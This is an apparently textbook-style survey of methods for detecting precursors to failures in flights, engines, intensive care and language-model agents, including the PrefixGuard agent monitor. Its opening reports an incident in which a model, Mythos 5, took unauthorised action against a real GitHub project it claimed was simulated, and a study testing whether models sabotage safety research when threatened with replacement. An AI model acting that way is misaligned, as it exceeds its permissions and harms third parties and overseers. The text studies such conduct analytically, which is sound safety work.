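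The institute calls this pattern motivated reasoning, partly because the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never that simulated targets were real. This asymmetry is weak evidence if few of the replays gave the model a chance to make the opposite mistake.

Anthropic replayed the scenario from one point in the transcript with different models. Mythos 5 began the unauthorised action in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the conduct. But these rates apply only to that point in one run, after earlier steps had led there. The original test also gave the model open internet access and had some safety filters disabled, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

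The same approach can test several possible motives at once. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two models frequently refused to engage. If the threat of replacement were a strong motive for sabotage, we would expect some sabotage in the scenarios that included it. This inference holds only if the models behaved as they would in real use, so Souly and colleagues also checked whether the models could distinguish the test runs from real deployment data, and found that none could do so reliably.

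## What a precursor is, and how to find one when only the outcome is known

An operator who knows exactly what an agent is pursuing may still not know whether its current run is about to fail. To find out early, the operator looks for *precursors*, which are events before an adverse event that raise its probability. Let $h_t$ be everything the log contains up to step $t$, and let $F$ be the adverse event. Something that happens at step $t$ is a precursor if

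$$P(F \mid h_t) > P(F \mid h_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a cart has made 1,000 trips and broken down on 20 of them, or 2%. The figures below are invented.

| Event during the trip | Trips with the event | Breakdowns on those trips | Breakdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart carries an unusual load | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| The cart drives through the puddle | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| A wheel bearing overheats | 50 | 15 | 30% |
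| The bearing squeals | 40 | 14 | 35% |

The unusual load is an *anomaly*, an observation that is unusual relative to reference data, but it is not a precursor because it does not change the risk. Driving through the puddle is a precursor even though it happens on a fifth of all trips and so is not an anomaly.

A precursor need not cause the failure. If the squeal comes from the heat, muffling the squeal wouldn't prevent any breakdowns, but cooling the bearing might. It is seldom possible to tell from the log alone which events are causes, because that depends on what would happen if someone intervened. Once the log shows that the bearing is hot, the squeal is a much weaker precursor, since it then raises the risk only from 30% to 35%. A precursor also has to come before the failure, so an alarm that sounds as the wheel locks doesn't count, because it detects the breakdown itself.

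Researchers define "precursor" in slightly different ways. *Multi-Class Multiple Instance Learning for Predicting Precursors to Aviation Safety Events* (2021) requires only that the event come earlier and correlate with the failure. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, counts every moment when the estimated probability of an incident exceeds a threshold. By that definition, a bearing that overheats in lane 1 and stays hot is still a precursor in lanes 2 and 3. We need the level of risk to decide whether to stop the cart, and we can find where the trouble began by looking for where the risk rose.

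### A corrected approach and a failure without warning

*Discovery of Precursors to Adverse Events using Time Series Data* (Janakiraman, Matthews and Oza, 2016) describes a flight that was too fast or too high from about 800 to 300 seconds before landing. The pilot corrected this before the aircraft descended to 1,000 feet, the height by which an approach has to be stable, and landed normally. Suppose the risk of an aborted landing rose from 5% to 30% and then fell to 3%. Being too fast or too high was a precursor because it raised the risk, even though no failure followed.

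Fast approaches also occur in flights that land safely, so a method that looks for patterns found only in failed runs would miss this precursor. For this reason, the researchers score each moment by its effect on risk, regardless of how that flight ended.

Some failures have no precursor. If a branch falls on the cart without warning, the risk stays at 2% until the branch lands, and no method can do better than predict 2%. Other failures have a precursor that the log omits, such as an overheating bearing when the log holds only positions. A method that assumes every failed run contains a precursor will wrongly pick out some moment even when the log contains no warning.

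### What "without labels" can mean

Hardly anyone marks precursors by hand. Janakiraman and colleagues report that an expert needs a couple of hours to review one flight. Methods that work "without labels" can still differ considerably in the information they use.

| What people have marked | What a method can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs failed | How failed runs differ from successful ones | Some differences have nothing to do with how the failure began |
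| Which runs were normal | What normal operation looks like | Unusual events may be harmless |
| Nothing | What most runs have in common | If most runs are poor, the method learns a poor standard |

Janakiraman and colleagues call their search for precursors unsupervised because the precursors are not labelled, but their method needs an outcome label for every flight. A one-class detector trains only on normal runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

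### ADOPT: precursors from inverse reinforcement learning

Janakiraman, Matthews and Oza, of NASA's Ames Research Center, developed ADOPT (Automatic Discovery of Precursors in Time Series), an algorithm that uses IRL to identify which moments of a flight were bad. They applied it to *go-arounds*, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. The data covered about 1,000 flights to Dallas-Fort Worth airport, half of them with a go-around. Each record has 41 variables, measured at about 250 points in time. They include the aircraft's position and speed, the weather, delays at the airport and the distance to the nearest aircraft.

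ADOPT treats the flights that landed normally as expert demonstrations and the others as non-expert ones. It defines a precursor as an inferior decision associated with a higher likelihood of the adverse event.

#### Fitting the reward

The reward is a weighted sum of 5,000 features, $R(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i(s)$. Each feature is a bell-shaped function that is close to 1 when the flight is near one particular combination of the 41 variables, and close to 0 elsewhere. Let $\lambda_i$ be the average discounted total of feature $i$ over a flight. ADOPT chooses the weights that put the safe flights as far ahead of the aborted ones as possible:

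$$\max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i\left(\lambda_i^{\text{safe}} - \lambda_i^{\text{aborted}}\right) \quad \text{subject to } |\alpha_i| \le 1.$$

This is a linear programme whose only constraints limit each weight separately, so we can solve it by hand. If safe flights have more of a feature, its best weight is $+1$. If aborted flights have more of it, the best weight is $-1$. Applied to the cart, with invented averages per trip, the method gives these weights:

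| Feature | Safe trips | Failed trips | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches of lane | 2.4 | 1.2 | $+1$ |
| Puddles | 0.2 | 0.6 | $-1$ |
| Green crates on board | 0.51 | 0.50 | $+1$ |

Green crates get as much weight as stretches of lane, although a difference of 0.01 is probably chance. With 5,000 features and about 800 training flights, ADOPT must have fitted many such chance differences.

The held-out check suggests that it did. On the training flights, the safe group's average value exceeded the aborted group's by 55.42. On about 200 held-out flights, the learned reward still favoured the safe group, but the gap was 10.32, less than a fifth as large. Even that gap is probably too large, because the researchers had also used those flights to choose the number and width of the features.

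#### Whose objective is it?

The reward that ADOPT fits separates safe flights from aborted ones, but it need not be any pilot's objective. Ng and Russell's algorithm keeps adding policies to compare with the expert, whereas ADOPT compares the safe flights only once, with the aborted flights. The safe pilots' behaviour is therefore not guaranteed to be optimal under the reward it finds.

The cart's weights show how misleading this can be. They give $+1$ for each stretch of lane, so a cart that maximised this reward would prefer a longer detour. If roadworks lengthened the long route, we would expect a real cart to use it less, but the fitted reward predicts that the cart would use it more.

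The labels cause a second difficulty. A pilot who responds to a bad approach with a go-around has often made the right decision, yet ADOPT counts the whole flight as the work of a non-expert. Many of the 41 variables are also outside the pilot's control. If go-arounds are more common when the airport is busy, the method will penalise busy conditions, and that penalty will reflect traffic at Dallas-Fort Worth rather than what pilots want.

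ADOPT may still find precursors. Heavy traffic, for example, can be a good precursor to a go-around. But finding precursors would not show that ADOPT had recovered an objective.

#### From reward to precursor index

ADOPT next estimates a value function, $V(s)$, which is the discounted reward still to come from state $s$ if the flight continues as safe flights do. For every state in the safe flights, it adds up the discounted rewards from there to the end of the flight, then fits a linear regression that predicts this total from the state. Because the regression is fitted only to safe flights, its values for the dangerous states that those flights seldom visit are extrapolations.

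The logs don't contain the pilot's control inputs. ADOPT therefore treats each change from one state to the next as an action, and uses past data to list the states that a flight could have reached. The *loss in expected utility* at step $k$ compares the best of these with what happened:

$$\text{LiEU}_k = V(s^*_{k+1}) - V(s_{k+1}).$$

Here $s^*_{k+1}$ is the reachable state with the highest value. The score is close to the negative of the advantage, which is the value lost through a single choice. But since every change of state is treated as an action, a gust that pushes the aircraft off course also counts as a bad decision. That is suitable for finding precursors, but it would be an unfair way to judge the pilot.

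The *precursor index* combines this loss with the reward of the current state, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PI}_k = w_1\,\text{LiEU}_k + w_2\,(1 - R_k), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

With equal weights, a loss of 0.8 in a state with reward 0.3 gives an index of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.75$. ADOPT reports a precursor wherever the index exceeds a chosen threshold. A low threshold produces many false alarms, and a high one misses precursors. The researchers had no marked precursors, so they couldn't determine the best threshold.

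The second term keeps the index fairly high while an aircraft is still too fast, even if the pilot is already slowing down. Janakiraman and colleagues scale the values "for a given test flight", which may also cause problems. If that means using each flight's own smallest and largest values, the worst step of a faultless flight gets the same loss score as the worst step of a dangerous one.

#### Comparison with a captain

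The researchers selected four new flights and asked a former airline captain to review them without seeing ADOPT's results.

| Flight | When the index was high | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Go-around after a fast approach | 160 to 130 seconds before the go-around, and again at about 50 seconds | Ground speed was well above normal |
| Go-around behind another aircraft | 270 to 210 seconds before | The other aircraft was unusually close |
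| Normal landing after a correction | Roughly 800 to 300 seconds before landing | Speed or altitude was high, then returned to normal |
| Normal landing | Never above the threshold | Speed and altitude stayed normal |

The captain confirmed the precursors in both go-arounds. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that four flights are too few to estimate how often ADOPT misses a precursor or raises a false alarm. The precursors were also fairly obvious. In the first flight, the ground speed was visibly above the normal range, so a simple speed limit would have flagged it too. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that ADOPT finds anything a simpler rule would miss.

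### Multiple-instance learning: one suspicious moment per flight

Janakiraman later dropped IRL and used *multiple-instance learning* to train a network directly on the outcome labels. In this method, the training data come in bags, and only the bags have labels. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. Each flight is a bag, and its successive moments are the items.

The network reads the flight in order and produces a probability $p_t$ at each step, based on everything up to that point. The flight's overall probability is the largest of these, $\hat y = \max_t p_t$, and training compares $\hat y$ with the flight's label. This pushes every $p_t$ towards 0 for a flight without an incident, whereas only one $p_t$ has to get close to 1 for a flight with an incident.

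Suppose the probabilities in a failed flight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. Raising the earliest probability to 0.8 leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't reward the network for warning sooner. Training also lowers the probability at a precursor that was later corrected, such as when a flight came in fast and then slowed down, even though the risk at the fast moment was real.

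Janakiraman tested the method on Airbus A319 and A320 flights by a European airline, including about 500 that were too fast around the 1,000-foot point. Each record had about 60 variables, sampled every quarter of a nautical mile over the last 25 miles. He removed airspeed and variables that closely follow it because the label was calculated from airspeed.

| Method | AUC on test flights |
|---|---|
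| Full network | 0.984 |
| Network without memory of earlier steps | 0.945 |
| Support vector machine with some history | 0.880 |
| ADOPT | 0.828 |

AUC here measures how well a method ranks flights with an incident above flights without one. ADOPT was not designed to classify whole flights, and Janakiraman says the comparison is not entirely fair to it. Still, if ADOPT's reward serves to separate the two groups, a network trained for that purpose separates them much better.

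The score of 0.984 is less informative about early warning, because the records run to touchdown and the largest probability can come during or after the incident. The individual flights are more useful evidence. In many flights with an incident, the probability rose before the 1,000-foot point, often because the pilot had set the flaps late. About 85% of normal flights had their final flaps set a mile before that point, compared with 12% of flights that were too fast. Late flaps may have kept the speed high, but pilots may also have delayed the flaps because they were already flying too fast, as Janakiraman suggests for one of the flights.

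He also examined two false alarms. In one, the speed setting was too high about 10 miles out and came down once the autopilot was on, so the warning was reasonable when it appeared. In the other, the flaps were late but the speed stayed normal, and Janakiraman calls this a true model error. That seems too harsh. By the percentages above, about 15% of flights with late flaps would have no incident in a sample with equal numbers of the two kinds of flight, so one such flight doesn't show that the estimated risk was wrong.

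A method trained on outcomes can also cover several kinds of incident. *Multi-Class Multiple Instance Learning for Predicting Precursors to Aviation Safety Events* forecast both excessive speed and an excessive path angle on approach. A separate classifier for each kind worked better than one network with several outputs.

### PrefixGuard: warnings for language-model agents

Language-model agents produce a similar log. Each step records an action, such as a command or tool call, and the response to it. At the end, an automatic check decides whether the agent completed the task. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on these final results.

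They turn the verdict into a target for every step by choosing a *warning horizon* $H$. In a run of $T$ steps, step $t$ has the target 1 if the run failed and $T - t \le H$, and 0 otherwise. In a failed run of 20 steps with $H = 3$, steps 17 to 20 count as dangerous, but step 5 counts as safe even if the agent made its fatal mistake there. With $H = \infty$, every step of a failed run counts as dangerous, including those before anything went wrong. The targets therefore mark time before failure and don't locate a precursor.

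The monitor represents each step by the words in its record and assigns it to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network uses these event types to update the estimated risk of failure. The alarm threshold is set using a separate set of successful runs, so that about 10% of them should trigger a false alarm.

The team used more than 60,000 runs from four benchmarks. In the table, the lead is the share of the run remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

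| Benchmark | Failures caught, $H=3$ | Failures caught, $H=\infty$ | Lead, $H=3$ | Lead, $H=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 66% | 4% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 88% | 17% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 70% | 6% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 88% | 22% | 62% |

With a longer horizon, the monitor warns much earlier but usually catches somewhat fewer failures. At every horizon, PrefixGuard was better than all four older monitoring methods at ranking dangerous steps above safe ones. The older methods often caught many failures too, but mostly just before the run ended.

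Most of the improvement came from the recurrent network and the detailed step records. The event types slightly reduced accuracy, but the team uses them to build a small state machine, averaging 5 to 32 states, that an engineer can read. In one failed customer-service run, the alarm sounded at step 13 of 20, when the agent was repeating repairs to a phone without changing its network mode. In a successful run of the same task, the agent started the same way, then checked the network mode and fixed the fault.

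A run can also receive a successful final verdict despite problems along the way. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for handling retail orders, such as cancelling only orders that are still pending, and found that 21 of 265 successful runs broke at least one. A monitor trained only on final verdicts learns to treat those runs as good.

#### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can predict failure well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, without using any information about what the agent did. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, the same as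 guessing.

The problem is severe in large datasets because nearly all comparisons are between runs of different tasks. On one set of 80,036 runs, a predictor that did not observe the run had an AUC of 0.945 overall but 0.500 within a task. A predictor that did observe the run had a within-task AUC of 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five and 0.653 after twenty. In a simulation, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

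The concern also applies to PrefixGuard, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test. Every task in its test set also appears in its training set, and the words in a step record can identify the task, so the monitor could predict failure partly from the task's difficulty. Difficulty can't explain all of its performance, because with a finite horizon the monitor also has to distinguish late steps from early ones in the same run. It is unknown how well the monitor would work on unfamiliar tasks.

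*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that simple classifiers could separate successful from failed attempts at the same task, on three benchmarks and with three models. Each classifier was fitted to a single task, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their predictors on tasks that were not in the training data. Signs of failure may therefore exist but differ between tasks.

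Agents also recover from bad starts, like the pilot who slowed down in time. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty midway through a long research task is a poor predictor of the outcome, because an unsure agent may switch to a better line of search. A confident agent can also go wrong later.

#### Measuring the loss by restarting the agent

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tries to get closer to the start of the failure by training on the first critical error that the agent never corrects. A person or another model must find that error by reading the log.

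Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such judgements are right. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the exact situation after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of successful continuations estimates $V(h_t)$, the probability of success from that point. The drop at step $t$ is

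$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

The drop directly measures the rise in the probability of failure, so a step with a positive drop is a precursor by the definition at the start of this section. ADOPT's loss in expected utility is also a difference between values, but it comes from a fitted reward and compares each step with the best alternative, whereas Shen and colleagues compare each step with what the same agent does on average.

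In one run, nine of 32 continuations started just before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 started just after it did. At that step the agent only ran a search, which led it to the wrong part of the program. Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop in success rate typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of them it came no later than the agent's first edit.

Four language models also read the failed runs and marked the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the probability of success did not fall, and only 7 of 162 marks were on the step with the largest drop. The models tended to mark the point where a wrong idea became visible in the text, which could be well after the agent had adopted it. The two newest models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

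In 17 of the failed runs, a single step accounted for at least half the loss. In the other 30 the loss was gradual, so looking for a single precursor would have been a mistake. The measurements take a lot of computation, about 331 continuations per run, and even so they often can't identify the exact step. They still seem useful, because fresh attempts that began at a point chosen from the measurements succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

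Restarting works for software because an engineer can restore an earlier state exactly. Nobody can do that with an aircraft or a patient, so their change in risk has to be estimated with a model.

### HEPA: learning from unlabelled data first

Operators often have years of sensor readings but only a few recorded failures. *HEPA* (Petersen, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) uses the unlabelled readings to train most of its model. One network, the encoder, summarises past readings. A second, the predictor, learns to use that summary to predict a summary of the next stretch of readings. Predicting a summary instead of the exact readings lets the model ignore unpredictable noise.

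The team then freezes the encoder and trains the predictor on labelled events. These labels give the time of each event, which is more than a plain outcome label contains. For each future step $j$, the model estimates a hazard $\lambda_j$, the probability that the event happens then if it has not happened before. The probability of an event within $\Delta t$ steps is

$$p(t, \Delta t) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\Delta t}(1 - \lambda_j).$$

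If the hazards for the next two steps are 0.1 and 0.2, the probability of an event in that time is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$.

On simulated jet engines that wear out slowly, HEPA's AUC, averaged over different values of $\Delta t$, was 0.786 with failure times for all 85 training engines and 0.724 with failure times for only two. Guessing scores 0.5, so HEPA kept 78% of its improvement over guessing (0.224 of 0.286). Petersen and colleagues describe it as keeping 92% of the performance, which is the ratio of the two scores without subtracting 0.5. On a harder set of engines, going from 100 labelled engines to two reduced the score from 0.853 to 0.635, and only 38% of the improvement remained.

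The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. HEPA had the best score on 10 of 14 datasets with all the labels, and on 6 of 14 with a tenth of them. For water contamination its score fell from 0.88 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

Petersen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Let $I(H_t; E)$ be the information that the summary of the past contains about the event $E$, and $I(H^*; E)$ the information in the summary of the future. Under some assumptions,

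$$I(H_t; E) \ge I(H^*; E) - C L^2 \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the predictor's error, and $C$ and $L$ depend on the data. When wear builds up gradually, the future is fairly predictable, $\varepsilon$ is small and the past must contain much of the information. When a failure comes without warning, the past contains no information about it. The error $\varepsilon$ then stays too large for the formula to guarantee anything, however much unlabelled data the model has.

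This explains the engines well, but it is harder to apply in advance. Petersen and colleagues describe the water data as having extended precursors when discussing HEPA's good results on it, but as having weak precursors when discussing a test in which the predicted pattern did not appear. An operator with a new machine would have to find out by experiment whether its precursors are extended or weak.

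### Unusual decisions in intensive care

*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) uses IRL without outcome labels to look for poor treatment decisions in the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. Outcomes can be misleading here because the sickest patients may die despite excellent care.

Their method has four steps:

1. Group the patients' measurements into 200 states, and fit a reward to all the clinicians' decisions with maximum entropy IRL.
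2. At each step, compare the expected reward of the chosen treatment, $r_{\text{sel}}$, with that of the best one, $r_{\text{opt}}$.
3. Score each patient's record by $e^{m}$, where $m$ is the average of $r_{\text{sel}} - r_{\text{opt}}$, and remove those with the lowest scores. The main analysis removes half.
4. Fit the reward again to the records that remain.

If a patient's record has three decisions with losses of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, then $m = -0.2$ and the score is 0.82. The comparison in step 2 uses only the patient's next state, so it would miss a treatment whose harm appears hours later. ADOPT's value function is meant to capture these delayed effects.

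The method can fit a reward that favours the usual treatments even when they are wrong, and it would then remove the clinicians who were right. A decision may also look odd because the clinician saw something at the bedside that nobody recorded. Benac and colleagues studied this problem in similar data.

Bovenzi and colleagues found that records with low scores tended to end in states with low rewards, particularly for sepsis. But those rewards come from the same clinicians' decisions, so this is weak support. Death in hospital is a more independent check, and it had no significant association with the removed records for either low blood pressure ($p = 0.29$) or sepsis ($p = 0.51$). The researchers note that death is a crude measure and suggest looking at length of stay or the return to normal vital signs. Until someone links the flagged decisions to an outcome of that kind, they are anomalies,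 and there is no evidence that they are precursors.

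## Alarms learned from normal operation alone

ADOPT and PrefixGuard both require information about which runs failed. An operator may not have it, because a new machine may never have failed, and crashing a robot repeatedly to collect examples is expensive. A *one-class detector* is trained only on normal runs. It scores each new run by how far that run departs from the normal ones and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

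Alarms learned from normal operation alone work if failures first appear as departures from normal behaviour. A one-class detector could catch the cart's overheating bearing, but it would probably miss the puddle, which is too common to stand out, and raise a false alarm over an unusual but harmless load. An operator can't learn from normal runs alone what share of failures will begin with unusual behaviour, as the bearing's does.

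### Scoring a departure

One common score is *reconstruction error*. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input. Suppose a healthy cart's bearing always runs 10 degrees hotter than its motor. After training on healthy data, the network can store only the motor's temperature and compute the bearing's from it. If the motor is at 40 degrees, the network rebuilds the bearing's temperature as 50. If the bearing is actually at 75, the 25-degree error indicates a fault. The compression has to be tight, because a network that can store both temperatures will rebuild the abnormal reading just as well.

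Another approach measures how far an observation lies from the normal data. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this while allowing for readings that usually move together:

$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal data and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. Suppose the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is 4.2. If the bearing is two above and the motor two below, $D^2$ is 80. Separate limits on each temperature would treat these cases alike.

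For camera images, researchers usually train a neural network to estimate how typical an observation is. In *random network distillation*, for example, one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to copy its outputs on normal data. The second network usually copies poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so the difference between the two outputs serves as a score for how unusual an observation is.

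A learned reward can also serve as the anomaly score. An observer fits IRL to normal runs and treats low reward as a sign of trouble. In the maximum entropy model with deterministic outcomes, a path's total reward is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. Among paths with the same start and destination, lower reward therefore means lower probability, so IRL is another way to estimate density.

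A reward could help when circumstances change. If roadworks close the long route, every cart has to drive through the puddle, and a detector that looks for low reward will flag them all. The advantage of taking the short route is now zero, because the cart has no better option, so a detector based on advantages would flag none of them. The IRL detectors described below don't compare actions with the available alternatives in this way.

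### Choosing the threshold

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold that limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. The operator sets aside some normal runs that the detector didn't train on and gives each run a single score, such as its highest score at any step.

Suppose there are 99 of these runs and the operator will accept false alarms on 5% of normal runs. The threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%. In general, with $n$ runs and a limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

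$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 19 runs and a 5% limit, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score observed. With fewer than 19 runs, even the highest score is too low a threshold to guarantee the 5% limit.

The argument requires the old and new runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the scores. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but summer calibration runs and winter runs of the cart are not. Ageing also breaks exchangeability, because the cart is older on each new trip than on any calibration trip. A wear detector may therefore raise more false alarms as the machine ages harmlessly.

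Even when the runs are exchangeable, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate for one particular set of 99 runs could easily be 3% or 7%. The guarantee also covers only normal runs, so a detector that assigned scores at random would meet the 5% limit and catch only 5% of failures.

### Unusual journeys

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) describes its method as the first use of IRL for anomaly detection, though ADOPT had already used IRL with outcome labels to look for precursors. The method fits a neural-network reward with maximum entropy IRL. The network has ten outputs, each trained on a different resample of the data. The score is their average, measured in standard deviations from the usual reward, and anything below $-2$ counts as an anomaly. A more cautious version flags an anomaly only if the ten outputs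 also agree fairly closely.

They tested it on two sets of GPS records without labelled anomalies, so they had to define their own. In the first, they learned a separate reward for each of ten people and added other people's journeys to the test data as anomalies. They also labelled a few odd detours by hand. In the second, they learned a single reward for 442 taxi drivers in Porto and counted trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalies. They cut these trips short so that a detector couldn't recognise them by their length.

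| Method | Personal journeys: anomalies found | Personal journeys: alarms that were right | Taxis: anomalies found | Taxis: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (local density) | 61% | 15% | 48% | 48% |
| One-class support vector machine (a boundary around normal data) | 62% | 17% | 49% | 47% |
| Autoencoder | 66% | 17% | 52% | 87% |
| Autoencoder with memory of earlier steps | 72% | 20% | 56% | 87% |
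| IRL | 85% | 31% | 57% | 92% |
| IRL, cautious version | 84% | 35% | 53% | 94% |

IRL was clearly better on the personal journeys, but on the taxis it was only slightly better than the autoencoder with memory. It also raised many false alarms. Anomalies made up 10% of the personal journeys in this test, so the figures imply that IRL flagged about a fifth of the normal ones and the autoencoder with memory flagged about a third. None of these anomalies was a failure, so the experiment tests only whether the method recognises unfamiliar journeys.

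### Adversarial IRL on a helicopter gearbox

*Learning Rewards, Not Labels* (Neupane, Dazeley and colleagues, 2026) applies AIRL to a gearbox, which makes no choices. Its main dataset contains vibration recordings from a helicopter gearbox as it developed a fatigue fault. The recordings contain no control inputs, so the researchers divide the signal into short windows and treat the current window as the state and the next window as the action. The healthy gearbox is the "expert", and the policy learns to produce the next window as the healthy gearbox would.

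This makes AIRL usable, but the learned reward describes how healthy vibrations follow one another. It isn't evidence that the gearbox pursues anything.

#### What the score measures

The researchers describe the learned reward as the anomaly score, but their formula uses the discriminator's confidence that each transition is healthy:

$$\text{Score} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t D(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

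AIRL's discriminator outputs $D = e^f / (e^f + \pi)$, which depends on the policy's probability $\pi$ as well as on $f$, which contains the reward and the shaping term. If a healthy transition has $e^f = 0.2$ and $\pi = 0.2$, then $D = 0.5$. A faulty transition with $e^f = 0.001$ and $\pi = 0.001$ also gives $D = 0.5$, although $f$ is lower by 5.3. The anomaly score rises only if $f$ falls by more than $\log \pi$ does, so a transition can have a far lower reward than a healthy one and still get the same score.

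The discriminator is trained to distinguish healthy transitions from the policy's imitations. Faulty transitions belong to neither group, so training also leaves their scores largely undetermined. Neupane and colleagues found that faulty samples did get high scores, so the method can work, but AIRL's theory doesn't explain why.

#### False alarms or earlier warnings?

The researchers trained the models on days 17 to 20, which they treated as healthy, and tested them on days 21 to 27. The dataset's organising committee placed the start of the fault on day 24.

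| Method | First alarm |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Day 21, recording 1 |
| Isolation forest (finds points that are easy to separate from the rest) | Day 21, recording 9 |
| One-class support vector machine | Day 21, recording 37 |
| Variational autoencoder | Day 21, recording 37 |
| SS-AD, a recent anomaly detector | Day 21, recording 50 |
| FRESH filter, another recent detector | Day 22, recording 127 |
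| Two autoencoders with memory | Day 22, recording 131 |
| AIRL | Day 22, recording 163 |
| Winner of the original data challenge | Day 23, recording 175 |
| Official onset | Day 24, recording 264 |
| Contextual bandit (reinforcement learning that ignores sequence) | None |

Neupane and colleagues call the alarms on day 21 premature and their own alarm an early warning, but the official onset doesn't support that distinction, because every alarm in the table came before it. Fatigue damage builds up gradually, and the researchers call the official date conservative, so some damage may have been detectable on day 21. If so, AIRL was slower to detect it than the simpler methods.

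The autoencoder's alarm looks suspicious. It sounded on the first test recording, so it may have been a reaction to some harmless difference between days 20 and 21, such as the load. We can't tell whether the other alarms on day 21 were also reactions to something harmless. For that, we would need to know how often each detector raises an alarm on healthy recordings it didn't train on, and the test includes no day known to be healthy. An inspection of the gearbox on day 21 would also have helped.

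How the researchers chose thresholds adds to the uncertainty. They mention Otsu's method and K-means, which can split a set of scores into a low group and a high one. These methods will find a high group even if the machine is healthy throughout. If the set included scores from after day 22, the threshold was also based on information that an operator would not have had that day.

After its first alarm, AIRL consistently flagged about 65% of recordings. This consistency is some evidence that it had detected a lasting change, though it did not flag about a third of the later recordings. The paper reports similar trends on two other datasets but gives no detection times for them.

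They also conclude from the contextual bandit's failure that a detector must model how one state leads to the next. This doesn't follow, because the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine also ignore the sequence of windows, and both raised alarms. The bandit could have failed for some other reason.

### Worn engines and old engines

Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, looked for wear in NASA data on simulated turbofan engines with 21 sensors each. Sensor readings depend on operating conditions such as altitude, so for the two datasets with several conditions, they trained a network to predict each reading from the conditions and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted readings. An LSTM autoencoder then compressed the data from every ten flight cycles into four numbers and rebuilt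 the data from them. The alarm threshold was the average error in rebuilding the training data plus a multiple, such as 2.5, of that error's standard deviation.

The data don't record when the wear began, so the team trained on the first 85% of each engine's life, left out the next 5%, and labelled the last 10% as degraded.

| Dataset | Degraded windows caught | False alarms on normal windows | Alarms that were right |
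|---|---|---|---|
| One operating condition, one kind of fault | 98% | 3.4% | 20% |
| Six conditions, one kind of fault | 80% | 1.8% | 37% |
| One condition, two kinds of fault | 100% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Six conditions, two kinds of fault | 73% | 1.5% | 34% |

Most alarms were false, even though the detector flagged few normal windows, because only about 1% of the windows in the evaluation were labelled degraded. In 1,000 windows from the first dataset, the detector would catch nearly all of the eight degraded ones but also flag about 34 of the 992 normal ones. Labelling the last 10% of complete engine lives as degraded would give a much higher share than 1%. The share may be lower here because NASA's test records stop before the engines fail. Sánchez and colleagues accept the false alarms because an unnecessary inspection costs much less than a missed fault.

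With this split, a detector can score better by recognising age. Suppose a seal inside each engine changes colour steadily over its life without affecting anything. The autoencoder would train only on the early colours, so a colour sensor would help it catch "degraded" windows. In these simulations, part of the change is real wear, because the engines fail through gradual damage to the compressor or fan. But we can't tell from high recall how much of the result comes from a fault and how much from ageing in general. The study doesn't include a detector that uses only the number of cycles flown, which would be a useful comparison.

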